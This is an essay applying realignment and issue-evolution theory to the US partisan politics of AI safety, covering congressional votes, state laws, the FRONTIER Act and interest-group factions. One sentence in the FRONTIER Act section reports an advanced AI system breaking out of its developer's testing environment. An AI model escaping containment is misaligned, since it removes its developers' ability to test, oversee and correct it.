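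Regional trends are better evidence for secular realignment. In New England, where Key had focused, Republicans held about twice as many House seats as Democrats between 1937 and 1958. Democratic identifiers began to outnumber Republican ones in the late 1950s, and by the late 1990s Democrats usually held more than 80% of the seats. The Plains states went from solidly Republican to evenly divided, and the Southwest went from heavily Democratic to Republican.

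Changes in House seats usually followed changes in party identification, sometimes by many years. Midwestern Democrats had caught up with Republicans in identification by the late 1950s but did not win a majority of the region's House seats until 1964. Republicans drew level again under Ronald Reagan in the 1980s but did not win their majority until 1994. Presidential votes often changed before identification did. Brady and Wilkins see this order in most regions, though not in all. On the Pacific coast, Republicans won most House seats from 1946 until the 1960s even though Democrats outnumbered them among voters.

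If AI safety followed the usual order, people might vote for a presidential candidate because of it years before they changed the party they identified with, and the House might change last. An unchanged House would then be weak evidence that no realignment was under way.

### The South

No region moved further than the South, in large part because of race. Brady and Wilkins's figures for the South cover ten states and leave out Texas, which they put in the Southwest.

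| Period | Southerners calling themselves Democrats | Southern House seats held by Democrats | Presidential elections in the ten states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1930s | about 84% | well over 90% | Democrats won every state in 1936 and 1940 |
| 1950s | fell below 80% | well over 90% | Republicans won three states in 1952 and four in 1956 |
| 1970s | about 67–70% | about two thirds (1978) | Republicans won all ten in 1972, Democrats nine in 1976 |
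| Early 1990s | 57% (1992) | 70% (1990) | Democrats won four in 1992 |
| 2000 | a minority | a minority | Republicans won all ten |

One could argue that the South's critical election was 1952, 1972 or 1994, depending on which column one reads. Democratic identification fell by 27 points between the late 1930s and 1992, or about five points a decade. Generational replacement probably caused some of that decline, since few people who could vote in 1937 were still voting in 1992. But Gallup surveyed different people each time, so we can't tell from these polls how much of the decline came from Democrats changing party and how much from Democrats dying and their children becoming Republicans.

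Republican gains in the House lagged partly because the party had almost no organization in the South below the presidential level. In 1968 only 13% of the South's state legislators were Republicans, according to Campbell, and most serious candidates for the House come from state legislatures. In 1972 Richard Nixon carried 41 Southern House districts that had no Republican candidate for the House. By 1992 a third of the South's state legislators were Republicans, and the party had a House candidate in every Southern district that its presidential candidate carried. Republicans won 6 of the South's 104 House seats in 1960, 38 of 107 in 1980 and 66 of 105 in 2004.

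Voters who are ready to change party still need candidates to vote for. If a party became known nationally as the party of AI safety but ran no candidates who cared about it in the places where voters did, realignment could be similarly delayed.

### Was there a break in 1980?

Meffert, Norpoth and Ruhil (2001), in *Realignment and Macropartisanship*, studied the balance of party identification in the whole electorate, or macropartisanship, and reached a different conclusion about the same decades. They argued that the 1980 election, which Reagan won, set off a lasting growth in Republican identification that cut deeply into the lead Democrats had held since the 1930s. A popular president or a good economy can also lift a party for a while, but they found that neither presidential approval nor consumer confidence accounted for the shift.

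Brady and Wilkins's own numbers give this reading some support. They concede that, among elections after 1932, the Republican victories of the 1980s come closest to being critical. Nationally, Democratic identification did not change dramatically before 1980, but it then dropped from the mid-40s to about 35% by 1988 and stayed near a third.

Voter replacement can't have caused most of a fall that fast. Even if a fifth of the electorate had turned over in those eight years, the newcomers would have had to be 50 points less Democratic than the people they replaced. Many existing Democrats must have started calling themselves Republicans or independents.

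The case for gradual change rests on regional trends. The South began drifting away from the Democrats in the 1950s and was still doing so in the 1990s, while New England moved towards them. These opposite movements partly cancelled out, so the national average changed little before 1980 and then shows a sudden shift. In the South, the change was gradual, with a faster period in the middle.

The size of the break also depends on the survey. Between 1984 and 2004 the National Election Studies found 3 to 10 points more Democrats than Gallup did, which makes the Democrats' fall look smaller. But the National Election Studies samples are known not to match the actual turnout or presidential vote. When Campbell reweighted them to correct this in *Explaining Politics, Not Polls*, party identification looked steadier from year to year and the shift towards the Republicans looked larger. That strengthens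 the argument that the change was lasting, but it doesn't help to decide whether it was sudden or gradual. Campbell himself describes a realignment in stages, starting in 1968.

The disagreement is partly about words. Meffert and his colleagues describe 1980 as triggering a growth in Republican loyalty, a sudden start to a gradual process. Key's 1959 article leaves room for that, since he thought some steps were bigger than others. He did not say how much bigger a step must be to count as a critical election, so both sides can describe the 1980s correctly. Meffert and his colleagues published 21 years after Reagan's victory, and Brady and Wilkins had nine more years of polls. If party loyalties began to shift over AI in 2028, scholars could still be arguing in the 2050s about whether that year was a turning point.

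## How a single issue becomes a party issue

Key's two models describe changes in who votes for which party, but they don't explain how Democrats and Republicans come to disagree about a particular issue, which would have to happen before AI safety became a party issue. Carmines and Stimson's *Issue Evolution, Population Replacement, and Normal Partisan Change* (1981) offers an explanation that does not depend on one dramatic election. In issue evolution, politicians divide over an issue first and voters follow over many years. The paper's main example is racial desegregation, on which the two parties swapped sides between the 1940s and the 1970s.

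### Why most issues disappear

Governments produce far more disputes than the public can follow. Carmines and Stimson's *Issue Evolution* (1989) compares issues to species competing for a limited supply of attention, and most die out. Losing politicians may raise a new issue to split the majority. A war or a depression may force one on the country. An old argument may become a new issue in a different setting, as the general dispute over government and markets did when it reached airline fares. Or a party's members may agree on the issues that brought them together but disagree about one that has not yet come up.

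By this reasoning, a party out of power has more to gain from a new issue such as AI safety than the party in power. But most attempts to introduce a new issue fail, and some leave the losing party worse off.

An issue can also become prominent without changing the party coalitions. In the early 1960s, Americans reacted to federal aid to schools much as they had to Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal programmes of the 1930s. Carmines and Stimson call an issue like this an organic extension. If voters came to see AI safety as one more argument about regulating business, Democrats and Republicans could disagree about it loudly without either party gaining or losing a group of voters. Other issues are so technical that officials settle them with little guidance from the public.

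Adams (1997), in *Abortion*, describes the rare kind of issue that changes the parties. It cuts across party lines, stays prominent for an unusually long time, and is "easy", meaning that people can form an opinion without expert knowledge. AI safety seems to cut across the parties, but it has not been prominent for long, if at all. Whether it is easy depends on how politicians present it. Most people can form an opinion on whether a company should test a dangerous product before selling it, but very few know which tests would catch a dangerous AI model.

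### From Congress to the voters

Suppose Democratic senators start voting for mandatory safety tests on AI models and Republican senators start voting against them. (The parties could just as well take the opposite sides.) Hardly any voters notice at first, because few people follow Senate votes.

Later, some voters learn where the parties stand. Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, call this clarity. It is highest when people see a difference between the parties and agree on which party takes which side. It is zero if, for example, a third of the public thinks Democrats favor AI testing more, a third thinks Republicans do, and the rest see no difference.

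A clear difference between the parties changes little by itself, because people rarely give up a party they have belonged to for years. Voters also have to care about the difference, so that supporters of testing come to like the Democrats more and opponents come to like the Republicans more. Carmines and Stimson call these feelings affect. The opinions of ordinary Democrats and Republicans separate only after that, and this separation is called issue alignment. A few people contribute to it by changing party because of the issue, but many more contribute as young people choosing a party for the first time, with no old loyalty to overcome.

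The process can stop at any step. Voters can't learn where the parties stand if the parties give no consistent signals. In *Beyond the Thermostat*, Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018) built 66 measures of public opinion on particular policies to test the idea that opinion works like a thermostat, with people wanting less of a policy when the government does more of it. Opinion followed this pattern on issues where the parties regularly opposed each other, but not on issues that stayed nonpartisan.

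When many voters notice a new division between politicians at once, there may be a critical moment, a visible jump in division among voters that is much smaller than the shift in a critical election. Carmines and Stimson presume that critical moments are fairly common and that most of them fade. After a few of them, the division keeps growing slowly for a long time as older voters die and younger ones enter the electorate already divided on the issue.

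Their 1981 article compared three models of issue evolution. The names appear in a review of their 1989 book by Bass, in *Whither Realignment?*: critical election, secular realignment, and dynamic growth, which combines features of the other two. With invented figures for the partisan gap on AI testing, the models look like this, with a critical moment that fades added for comparison:

| Model | Gap before | Gap two years later | Gap 20 years later |
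|---|---|---|---|
| Critical election | 2 points | 30 points | 30 points |
| Secular realignment | 2 points | 4 points | 30 points |
| Dynamic growth | 2 points | 12 points | 30 points |
| Critical moment that fades | 2 points | 12 points | 2 points |

Two years after an initial jump in party division over AI safety, nobody could tell dynamic growth from a critical moment that is about to fade. Which one it was would depend mainly on whether politicians kept disagreeing about the issue and new voters kept noticing the disagreement.

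According to Bass, the data on race fit dynamic growth better than a critical election. In 1981 Carmines and Stimson described the effect of desegregation as "a subtle but permanent change" in how the parties recruited new members. Such a change spreads only as fast as new generations replace older ones.

### Race, 1945 to 1980

To test the sequence, Carmines and Stimson measured each step separately for racial desegregation. For the politicians, they calculated each party's average position from roll-call votes in every session of both houses of Congress between 1945 and 1980.

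In 1945 the Republicans, still the party of Abraham Lincoln, were more liberal on race than the Democrats, many of whose leaders were Southerners. In the 1958 elections, liberal Democrats replaced many racially liberal northern Republicans in the Senate, and the gap between the parties began to shrink the next year. The Senate parties shifted sharply again in 1965, and from about 1970 they drifted further apart. The House parties shifted a little in 1959 and then steadily from 1965. By the end of the period, even Southern Democrats were less conservative on race than the Republican party as a whole.

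Voters were slow to see a difference between the parties on civil rights. In 1960 pollsters asked a national sample which party was more likely to see that Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing. Among those who answered, 22.7% named the Democrats, 21.3% named the Republicans, and 55.9% saw no difference. Clarity, the Democratic share minus the Republican share, was only 1.4 points. It rose steeply around 1964, when the Democrat Lyndon Johnson, who had just signed the Civil Rights Act, defeated the Republican Barry Goldwater, who had voted against it.

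To measure affect, Carmines and Stimson compared how warmly the most racially liberal quarter of respondents and the most racially conservative quarter felt about the parties in general. In 1956 and 1960, each group liked the two parties about equally. From 1964, the liberals clearly preferred the Democrats and the conservatives the Republicans.

To measure alignment, they subtracted the average racial attitude of people who called themselves Republicans from that of people who called themselves Democrats. The first sign of change came in a survey from November 1963, the year President Kennedy took up the civil rights movement's programme. Voters started to divide about four years after the Senate started to move. The gap kept widening during the 1970s, when race was no longer prominent in national politics. The whole process took more than 20 years.

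### How strong the statistical evidence is

Two trends can rise together without either causing the other, so Carmines and Stimson analyzed year-to-year changes. They first predicted changes in alignment from its own history, then measured how much adding another series improved the predictions. If the added series improves them, economists say it "Granger-causes" alignment. This is weaker than ordinary causation, because a third factor could affect one series sooner than the other.

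| Added to alignment's own history | Reduction in unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| Senate votes four years earlier | 11% |
| Senate votes four years earlier and House votes two years earlier | 34% |
| Clarity | 55% |
| Affect | 57% |
| Affect and clarity together | 56% |

Once the calculation included affect, neither clarity nor votes in Congress improved the predictions. Carmines and Stimson took this as evidence for their sequence, in which votes in Congress influence voters only by changing what they know about the parties, and that knowledge matters only by changing how voters feel.

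Their equation for affect, leaving out the error term, is:

ΔAlignment this year = 0.58 × ΔAffect this year + 0.27 × ΔAlignment last year

Here Δ means the change since the previous year. If affect rises by 10 points, alignment rises by 5.8 points in the same year, 1.6 the next and 0.4 the year after. The total is 10 × 0.58 / (1 − 0.27), or about 7.9 points, nearly all of it within three years. A single jump in affect in 1964 therefore can't account for alignment that was still growing in the late 1970s. Something must have kept affect rising, and the parties in Congress were still moving apart at the time.

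The evidence that affect and alignment move together is much stronger than the evidence that votes in Congress started the process. Many of the yearly figures are partly reconstructed because the surveys came about every two years. Carmines and Stimson assumed that clarity and affect did not change between surveys, and they filled some gaps in alignment by asking people to recall which party they used to support. When they repeated the analysis using only 13 observations that needed no such assumptions, affect alone explained 72% of the variation in alignment changes. Senate votes alone explained 12%, which could easily be due to chance, and Senate and House votes together explained 28%.

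A sceptic could also question whether affect caused alignment. Affect compares how racial liberals and racial conservatives feel about the parties, and alignment compares the racial attitudes of the parties' supporters. Both measure the association between racial opinions and party loyalty, mostly using the same surveys, so one would expect them to rise together even without a causal link.

The four-year delay describes one issue and is not a general rule about how long voters take to respond. Carmines and Stimson had reason to expect it because they already knew that the Senate had moved in 1959 and voters in 1963. They also did not claim that politicians control the process. Politicians send the public so many signals that nobody can know in advance which will take hold, and issue evolutions are "almost unknowable" before they happen.

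### Did politicians move first?

Schickler found in *Racial Realignment* (2016) that by the mid-1940s, support for civil rights was already linked with Democratic loyalty and liberal economic views in public opinion, state parties and Congress. If he is right, the famous leaders of the 1960s were among the last to take sides. National leaders avoided the question for as long as they could because they risked losing existing supporters, until the civil rights movement forced them to choose.

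KPFA's *Race, Labor, and the Liberal Project*, a radio programme about Schickler's book, traces the beginning to the late 1930s. The Congress of Industrial Organizations, a new union federation that supported civil rights, was growing, Black activists were campaigning for civil rights, and Southern Democrats were reacting against both. The alliance between unions and civil rights groups lasted. A. Philip Randolph, who organised the 1963 March on Washington, was also a vice president of the national union federation, according to the British Association for American Studies' *Book Review* of Schickler's work.

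The two accounts may disagree partly because they measure different things. Carmines and Stimson used party averages for Congress that began in 1945, by which time Schickler thinks the new pattern had already formed. Southern segregationists pulled the Democratic average down, so northern Democrats could have become quite liberal on race before the average showed it. National voter surveys have the same problem, because they group white Southerners and northern union members together as Democrats.

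The 1960 survey is compatible with both accounts, since voters could well see no difference between the national parties while national leaders were still refusing to take sides. A survey like that can't show whether the pressure for change began in Congress or among unions and local activists. If it began among unions and local activists, changes in Congress are still a useful sign of the shift, but a late one.

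Karol, a political scientist and one of Bawn's co-authors on the theory of parties as coalitions of groups, focuses on bargaining between politicians and organised groups. He argues that a party takes up an issue to keep a group in its coalition or win a new one, and that its leaders change their own positions to match. A reviewer of Karol's book praised its account of "timely and dramatic conversions" by leading politicians on abortion and civil rights.

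The accounts overlap more than they may seem to. In their 1989 book, Carmines and Stimson gave activists a large role, and Bass reports that they found an almost perfect fit between voters' image of each party and the positions of its activists. The remaining dispute, over who acts first, matters for AI safety because someone who watched only Congress and the president might miss a change already well advanced in state parties, unions or campaign groups.

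### Abortion

In August 1972, 69% of the delegates to the Republican National Convention favoured abortion rights, according to Stimson's *Tides of Consent*. He thinks the Democrats would then have been at least as reasonable a guess as the Republicans for the party that would come to oppose abortion. The next year the Supreme Court ruled in *Roe v. Wade* that the Constitution protected a right to abortion.

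Adams tracked 176 votes on abortion in Congress from 1973 to 1994. Until 1979, Republican senators split in about the same proportion as House Democrats. After that the parties diverged, and by 1994 more than 80% of Democratic votes were pro-choice and a similar share of Republican votes were pro-life, a gap of about 65 points. House Republicans were an exception, casting only about 20% of their votes for the pro-choice side throughout the period, and Adams had no explanation for this.

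The parties in Congress shifted on abortion mainly because new members replaced old ones. Most members voted the same way on the issue more than 90% of the time over their whole careers, and Adams found at most a couple who might have switched sides. George H. W. Bush's move from moderate to firmly pro-life was notorious because such switches were rare. Pro-life groups campaigned against pro-choice Republicans in primaries, and Adams suggests that even a one-point advantage for pro-life candidates could compound over time.

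Such a small advantage would probably not be enough. Suppose half of a party's legislators are pro-life and newcomers take 15% of its seats at each election. If 51% of the newcomers are pro-life, 50.7% of the party's legislators will be pro-life after seven elections. If 80% of the newcomers are, about 70% of the party's legislators will be. Adams expected the advantage to grow as pro-life activists gathered in one party and pro-choice activists in the other, and it must have grown a good deal.

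This seems to conflict with Karol's emphasis on conversion, but the two accounts may describe different politicians. A member of Congress can hold a seat for decades with an opinion that is unpopular in the party if local voters don't mind, but someone who wants a presidential nomination has to satisfy activists across the whole party. Bush did change his position before winning his nomination.

Voters followed later. Adams used the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey that asked about 30,000 people whether abortion should be legal in each of six situations. Overall opinion hardly changed in more than 20 years, but Republican voters were on average more pro-choice than Democratic voters until the late 1980s, when the two groups switched positions. The table shows the Democrats' lead over the Republicans in party identification, in percentage points, among three groups of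 voters.

| Opinion on abortion | 1972 | 1980 | 1984 | 1988 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would allow it in fewer than three situations | +34.8 | +16.0 | +16.8 | −3.3 | −17.7 |
| Would allow it in three to five situations | +28.9 | +17.9 | +11.4 | +10.5 | +9.8 |
| Would allow it in all six situations | +14.4 | +13.5 | +9.2 | +17.4 | +15.5 |

Abortion opponents left the Democrats in large numbers, while the party loyalties of the strongest supporters of abortion rights were about the same at the end of the period as at the start. Because opinions on abortion were stable overall, Adams thought many people had probably changed party rather than their view. He could not be sure because he did not have repeated interviews with the same people over the whole period. In later interviews, Carsey and Layman found both changes of party and changes of view.

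Not everyone who left the Democrats did so because of abortion. Many opponents of abortion were Southern Baptists, and the white South was already leaving the party.

The order of events is the best evidence that politicians led ordinary voters. If Democrats in Congress had been following Democratic voters, they should have become less pro-choice in the 1980s, but they became more so. Adams acknowledged that party activists might have influenced the politicians, as both Schickler and Karol would expect.

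On abortion, the parties in Congress began to diverge in 1979, and voters did so nearly ten years later, in the late 1980s. That delay was more than twice as long as the one on race. If the parties in Congress divided clearly over AI safety in 2026, the first visible split among voters would come around 2030 with a delay like the one on race, or in the mid-2030s with a delay like the one on abortion.

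### Why the parties took the sides they did

Stimson's remark about 1972 suggests that the parties chose sides almost by accident. Neil O'Brian, the political scientist who wrote *Roots of Polarization*, disagrees. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, he argued that when the parties divided over race, each brought in voters who already had liberal or conservative views on cultural questions. Similar combinations of opinions appear across the democratic world. If he is right, Republicans were likely to become the pro-life party once racial conservatives joined them, whatever their convention delegates thought in 1972.

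O'Brian's argument would make the parties' positions on AI safety easier to predict if supporters of safety rules already shared other opinions. If AI safety is a cross-cutting issue, those supporters don't consistently share other opinions, and either party could still take either side.

The parties kept disagreeing about taxes and welfare after they divided over abortion, so the new issue was added to the old ones instead of displacing them. Political scientists call this conflict extension. *Elite-level issue dynamics* (2017) compares it with issue evolution and ideological polarisation, using disputes over cultural issues in the United States from 1971 to 2008. It points out that many studies have confused the three by counting any rise in party division as support for their theory. The three differ in how conflict over the new issue relates to conflict over the old ones. So a growing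 party split on AI safety in Congress would not by itself show that an issue evolution had begun. If the split followed the existing one over regulation, it would look more like one of the organic extensions that Carmines and Stimson described.

### The environment and climate change

Environmental protection once had the support of both parties. The Senate passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 without a single vote against it, and large majorities of both parties voted to strengthen the law in 1990. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from cutting emissions or would seriously harm the American economy. By 2009 the parties were plainly divided on climate change, and only eight Republicans supported a bill to limit greenhouse gases that the House passed by 219 votes to 212.

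These dates are rough, because each vote depended on how a particular proposal was worded. The unanimous vote of 1997 hid disagreement, since senators could oppose an unequal treaty whether or not they wanted emissions cut. The parties had also been dividing over votes on other environmental subjects. *The Making of Partisan Issues* (Jochim, 2012) lists the environment among the issues on which the parties' relationship changed considerably.

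Gallup's polls already showed a partisan gap on the causes of global warming in 2001, so voters had begun to divide before the 2009 House vote, and possibly before most politicians had taken clear positions on climate. The gap has grown by an average of about 1.7 points a year for 25 years. This slow growth fits issue evolution, but the voting record doesn't establish that politicians moved first.

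Climate change and AI safety both involve technical risks that most people can't judge for themselves, and in both cases companies stand to lose money from regulation. Officials could have settled climate policy among themselves as a technical issue, but it divided voters deeply. Technical difficulty therefore may not keep AI safety out of party politics.

### Education, a party fight that faded

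Both parties supported federal aid to schools after the Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965. Ronald Reagan broke with this in his 1980 campaign by promising to abolish the new Department of Education. Evangelical groups strongly opposed federal involvement, and after Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, congressional Republicans fought President Clinton over education spending and national standards. An observer in 1996 might well have expected education to divide the parties as abortion had.

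In 2001 Congress passed the No Child Left Behind Act by large majorities of both parties, and the Republican president George W. Bush signed it. The law brought the largest increase in federal education spending since 1965 and gave the federal government a much bigger role in schools. The sharpest conflict had begun with Reagan's campaign about 20 years earlier and had lasted about six years.

Jochim traced party division in Congress on 18 issues from 1975 to 2004. Economic policy and labour divided the parties throughout, some issues regularly had support from both, and many others were partisan only for a time. She explains these differences by how much attention the public pays. Like Bawn and colleagues, she thinks organised groups have the most influence when few voters are watching. When an issue becomes prominent, politicians worry more about ordinary voters. A party with a poor reputation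 on the issue then has a reason to compromise, as the Republicans did on education.

The party fight over education therefore ended without the lasting division that Carmines and Stimson describe. Politicians had divided and voters could see the difference, but the Republicans were losing support over the issue and changed their position. This fits Geer's argument that well-informed parties avoid fighting over salient issues. But the Republicans did not change their position on abortion, which was at least as prominent, possibly because voters were fairly evenly split on it and neither party was clearly losing support.

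Jochim adds that low attention isn't enough to produce a party fight, because politicians have little reason to take opposing sides unless groups with competing interests have organised around the issue. If she is right, rivalry between AI companies and safety campaigners could divide Congress while few voters were watching, and a surge of public concern could then push the party with the worse reputation towards compromise. Carmines and Stimson would expect voters to divide only if they noticed the difference between the parties and cared about it. A rise in public attention to AI safety could therefore either spread the division to voters or persuade politicians to end it.

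## Where politicians and organised groups stand on AI safety

Issue evolution starts with politicians, and members of Congress already talk about AI largely along party lines. But they have rarely voted on it, and their most important vote was almost unanimous. President Trump and the states have made most of the decisions so far, and these have been more about who may regulate AI than about how to prevent a catastrophe.

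### What members of Congress say

In 2024 House leaders appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to a task force on AI, and all 24 backed its 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, told NOTUS that much of this cooperation had since "ground to a halt". He partly blamed Trump's hands-off approach.

In June 2026 the site's assistant editor, Anusha Mathur, tried to record where every member of Congress stood on AI. She used public statements and proposed bills to label members as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. She found enough material on 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents, a little under half of Congress. She then emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with her label, and changed some after ten interviews and 38 written replies. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and under 15% were critical. Among the Democrats,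 nearly 60% were critical and under 15% were positive.

Mathur calls her method subjective, but a bigger problem for anyone interested in AI safety is that her labels describe attitudes to AI in general. Her examples of positive signals include an article in which the Utah Republican Mike Lee argued for faster permits for AI infrastructure, and her examples of critical signals include a warning about privacy from the Oregon Democrat Ron Wyden. A senator could want data centres built quickly and still want the government to test the models that run in them.

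The Republicans seemed surer of their position than the Democrats. Tom McClintock of California wrote that "the less government is involved in this, the better", and others said that the United States had to stay ahead of China, though none of the Republicans Mathur spoke to opposed all regulation. Many Democrats disliked being called critical. In her first version, Mathur counted a dozen more Democrats as critical, but she reclassified them after their press staff phoned and wrote to protest. Dave Min of California had warned of "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI, but she moved him to the mixed group after he sent her a statement that also praised AI's innovations. The dozen changes lowered the share of Democrats she counted as critical by about nine points. Only one Republican office asked to change its label, from "mixed" to "positive".

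The Democrats' caution is a little surprising, since AI threatens union members' jobs and data centres worry environmentalists. Both groups belong to the Democratic coalition, and Bawn and colleagues would expect their demands to push the party towards a harder line. But the AI industry is spending heavily on elections, and some Democrats share the Republicans' fear of falling behind China.

### The 99–1 vote

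In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on most state and local AI laws into a large budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with all 47 members of the Democratic caucus and 52 of the 53 Republicans in favour.

Based on Mathur's figures alone, one would have expected a much closer vote. Leicht suggests one reason in *The Devil You Know*, an essay from later that year on the politics of the technology industry. Technology investors and their White House allies prefer to fight over policies few voters notice, and they did not fight hard for the ban once it became prominent and looked likely to lose. If he is right, the vote made Republicans look more united than they were, because a senator gains little by joining a side that is about to lose badly.

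Later events support this reading. Semafor reported that by November 2025 the ban was back under discussion and Republicans were openly split over it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican about to leave the House, wrote that states must keep the right to make laws "on AI and anything else".

The vote is also weak evidence of senators' views on AI safety, since the ban would have covered most kinds of state AI law. A senator who worried only about children using chatbots had as much reason to remove it as one who worried about losing control of advanced models.

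### Overriding the states without Congress

Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge them, and it barred states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal programme that pays for broadband. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what happened next. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a statement arguing that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor an agency has that power. At the end of November 2026, Congress had not passed a preemption law and the courts had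 not settled the dispute.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had challenged it in court but before any judge had ruled. The Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed a weaker law that relies on notices to consumers. The privacy centre complained that the new law removed many "safety and testing requirements". But the original law was mainly meant to stop automated systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending, so we can learn little from its replacement about AI safety in the sense used here.

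The order also divided Trump's supporters. Sanders and Schneier argued that it served wealthy technology companies at the expense of the populist voters Trump had brought into the Republican Party. They thought resistance to data centres might grow into a national movement and split Trump's coalition.

Trump has accepted some oversight of AI. In early June 2026 he signed an order on AI safety that, according to NOTUS, added some supervision of AI companies. In September the leading companies signed an accord at the White House promising to police themselves. He has preferred to let companies make their own commitments, and the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

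### Laws in California, New York and Florida

State legislation gives the clearest evidence of which party's politicians pass AI safety laws. By June 2026 California, New York and Illinois, all governed by Democrats, had laws on frontier (the most capable) AI models. California's law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Alex Bores sponsored New York's law, the RAISE Act. As of early December 2026, no federal statute had overridden any of these laws.

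Democrats have not agreed on how strict AI laws should be. Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, but a year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill passed by Democratic legislators. In New York, Axios reports, Governor Hochul and the progressive state senator Kristen Gonzalez both supported a moratorium on data centres, but Hochul's lasts one year and Gonzalez had wanted three.

In December 2025 Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, resisted the White House by proposing state rules on chatbots and data centres and arguing that an executive order could not override a state's laws. His proposals were mainly about children, consumers and electricity bills, so his opposition to Trump on federal power does not show that he wanted laws like those California and New York had passed.

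No state under Republican control appears on that list of frontier laws. But the list covers only three states, and California is home to most of the leading AI companies, so its legislators would have had reason to take up the subject whichever party was in charge. If politicians are splitting over AI safety, the split may be further along in state capitals than in Washington, much as Schickler found for civil rights.

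### Safety rules in exchange for preemption

Since June 2026, members of Congress have tried to settle both disputes in the same bill. A House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but left states free to regulate how people use AI. According to Roll Call, it would have overridden California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office said that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though the bill itself did not distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general would still have enforced the new federal standards.

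Critics came from both parties. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a very conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote that the draft was a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". It advised Congress not to pass the draft but thought that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

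In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, lists the bill's main requirements, which increase with the size of the developer: public descriptions of each model, plans for managing risk, independent audits and reports of serious incidents. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and members of both parties sounded alarmed. The Republican Erin Houchin pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The Democrat Suhas Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire".

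These six agreed that large developers should undergo audits. They found it harder to agree on what should happen to state laws. The bill would forbid states to impose new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary that called instead for "floor preemption". If a federal law required one audit a year, a floor would let a state that required two keep its rule, while every other state would have to accept at least one. Under the uniform standard in the July bill, the state could not require the second audit.

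In July Trahan had praised the bill for giving companies "a single, clear national standard", so the summary was a considerable change. She made it about two weeks after Democrats won the House, which may have left them with less need to compromise. The House never voted on the bill, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as waiting in committee, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January.

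The Senate's talks got no further. Senators on the Commerce Committee considered letting the commerce secretary require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) thought this bill was the most likely to pass that year, but senators disagreed over how far it should go. OpenAI was the company most in favour. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the bill would let the industry police itself, according to Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026).

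Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their joint bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, published a framework for frontier AI in October. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, Londono (2026) replied for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, that a federal framework could help consumers and companies, but only if it overrode state laws. Libertarians usually favour local government, but here Londono objected more to having 50 sets of rules.

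### The groups and what they want

Divisions among organised groups don't match party lines very well. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) identifies six factions. The table covers the four that matter most here, and its last row also draws on Semafor's reporting.

| Faction | Who supports it | What it wants | How it deals with the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology right | Venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Fast development and one federal law that overrides state laws | Close to Trump, but backs candidates in both parties |
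| AI safety groups | Anthropic, and researchers at AI companies | Binding rules for frontier developers | Backs candidates in both parties, so that both will own the issue |
| Left-wing populists | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Less power for the companies that control AI | Wants Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry |
| Right-wing populists | Some Trump supporters, social conservatives and politicians such as Hawley | Protection for workers, children and local communities | Wants Republicans to break with the technology companies |

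Gage's other two factions are AI ethics advocates, who have influence but spent nothing on the elections, and pragmatists, who help write the bills.

In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a joint letter from safety groups to the Senate's leaders (ARI, 2026). The groups asked for safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signatories included groups that few people would expect to agree on much else, such as the progressive Public Citizen and Demand Progress Action and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

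Populists combine AI safety with other complaints. Among them, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who usually votes with the Democrats, is closest to the safety groups' position. In August he asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development and stop building "machines that humans cannot control", according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). The same month, 19 members of the House, led by the progressive Democrats Greg Casar and Delia Ramirez, asked Speaker Mike Johnson for hearings after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents, MeriTalk reports.

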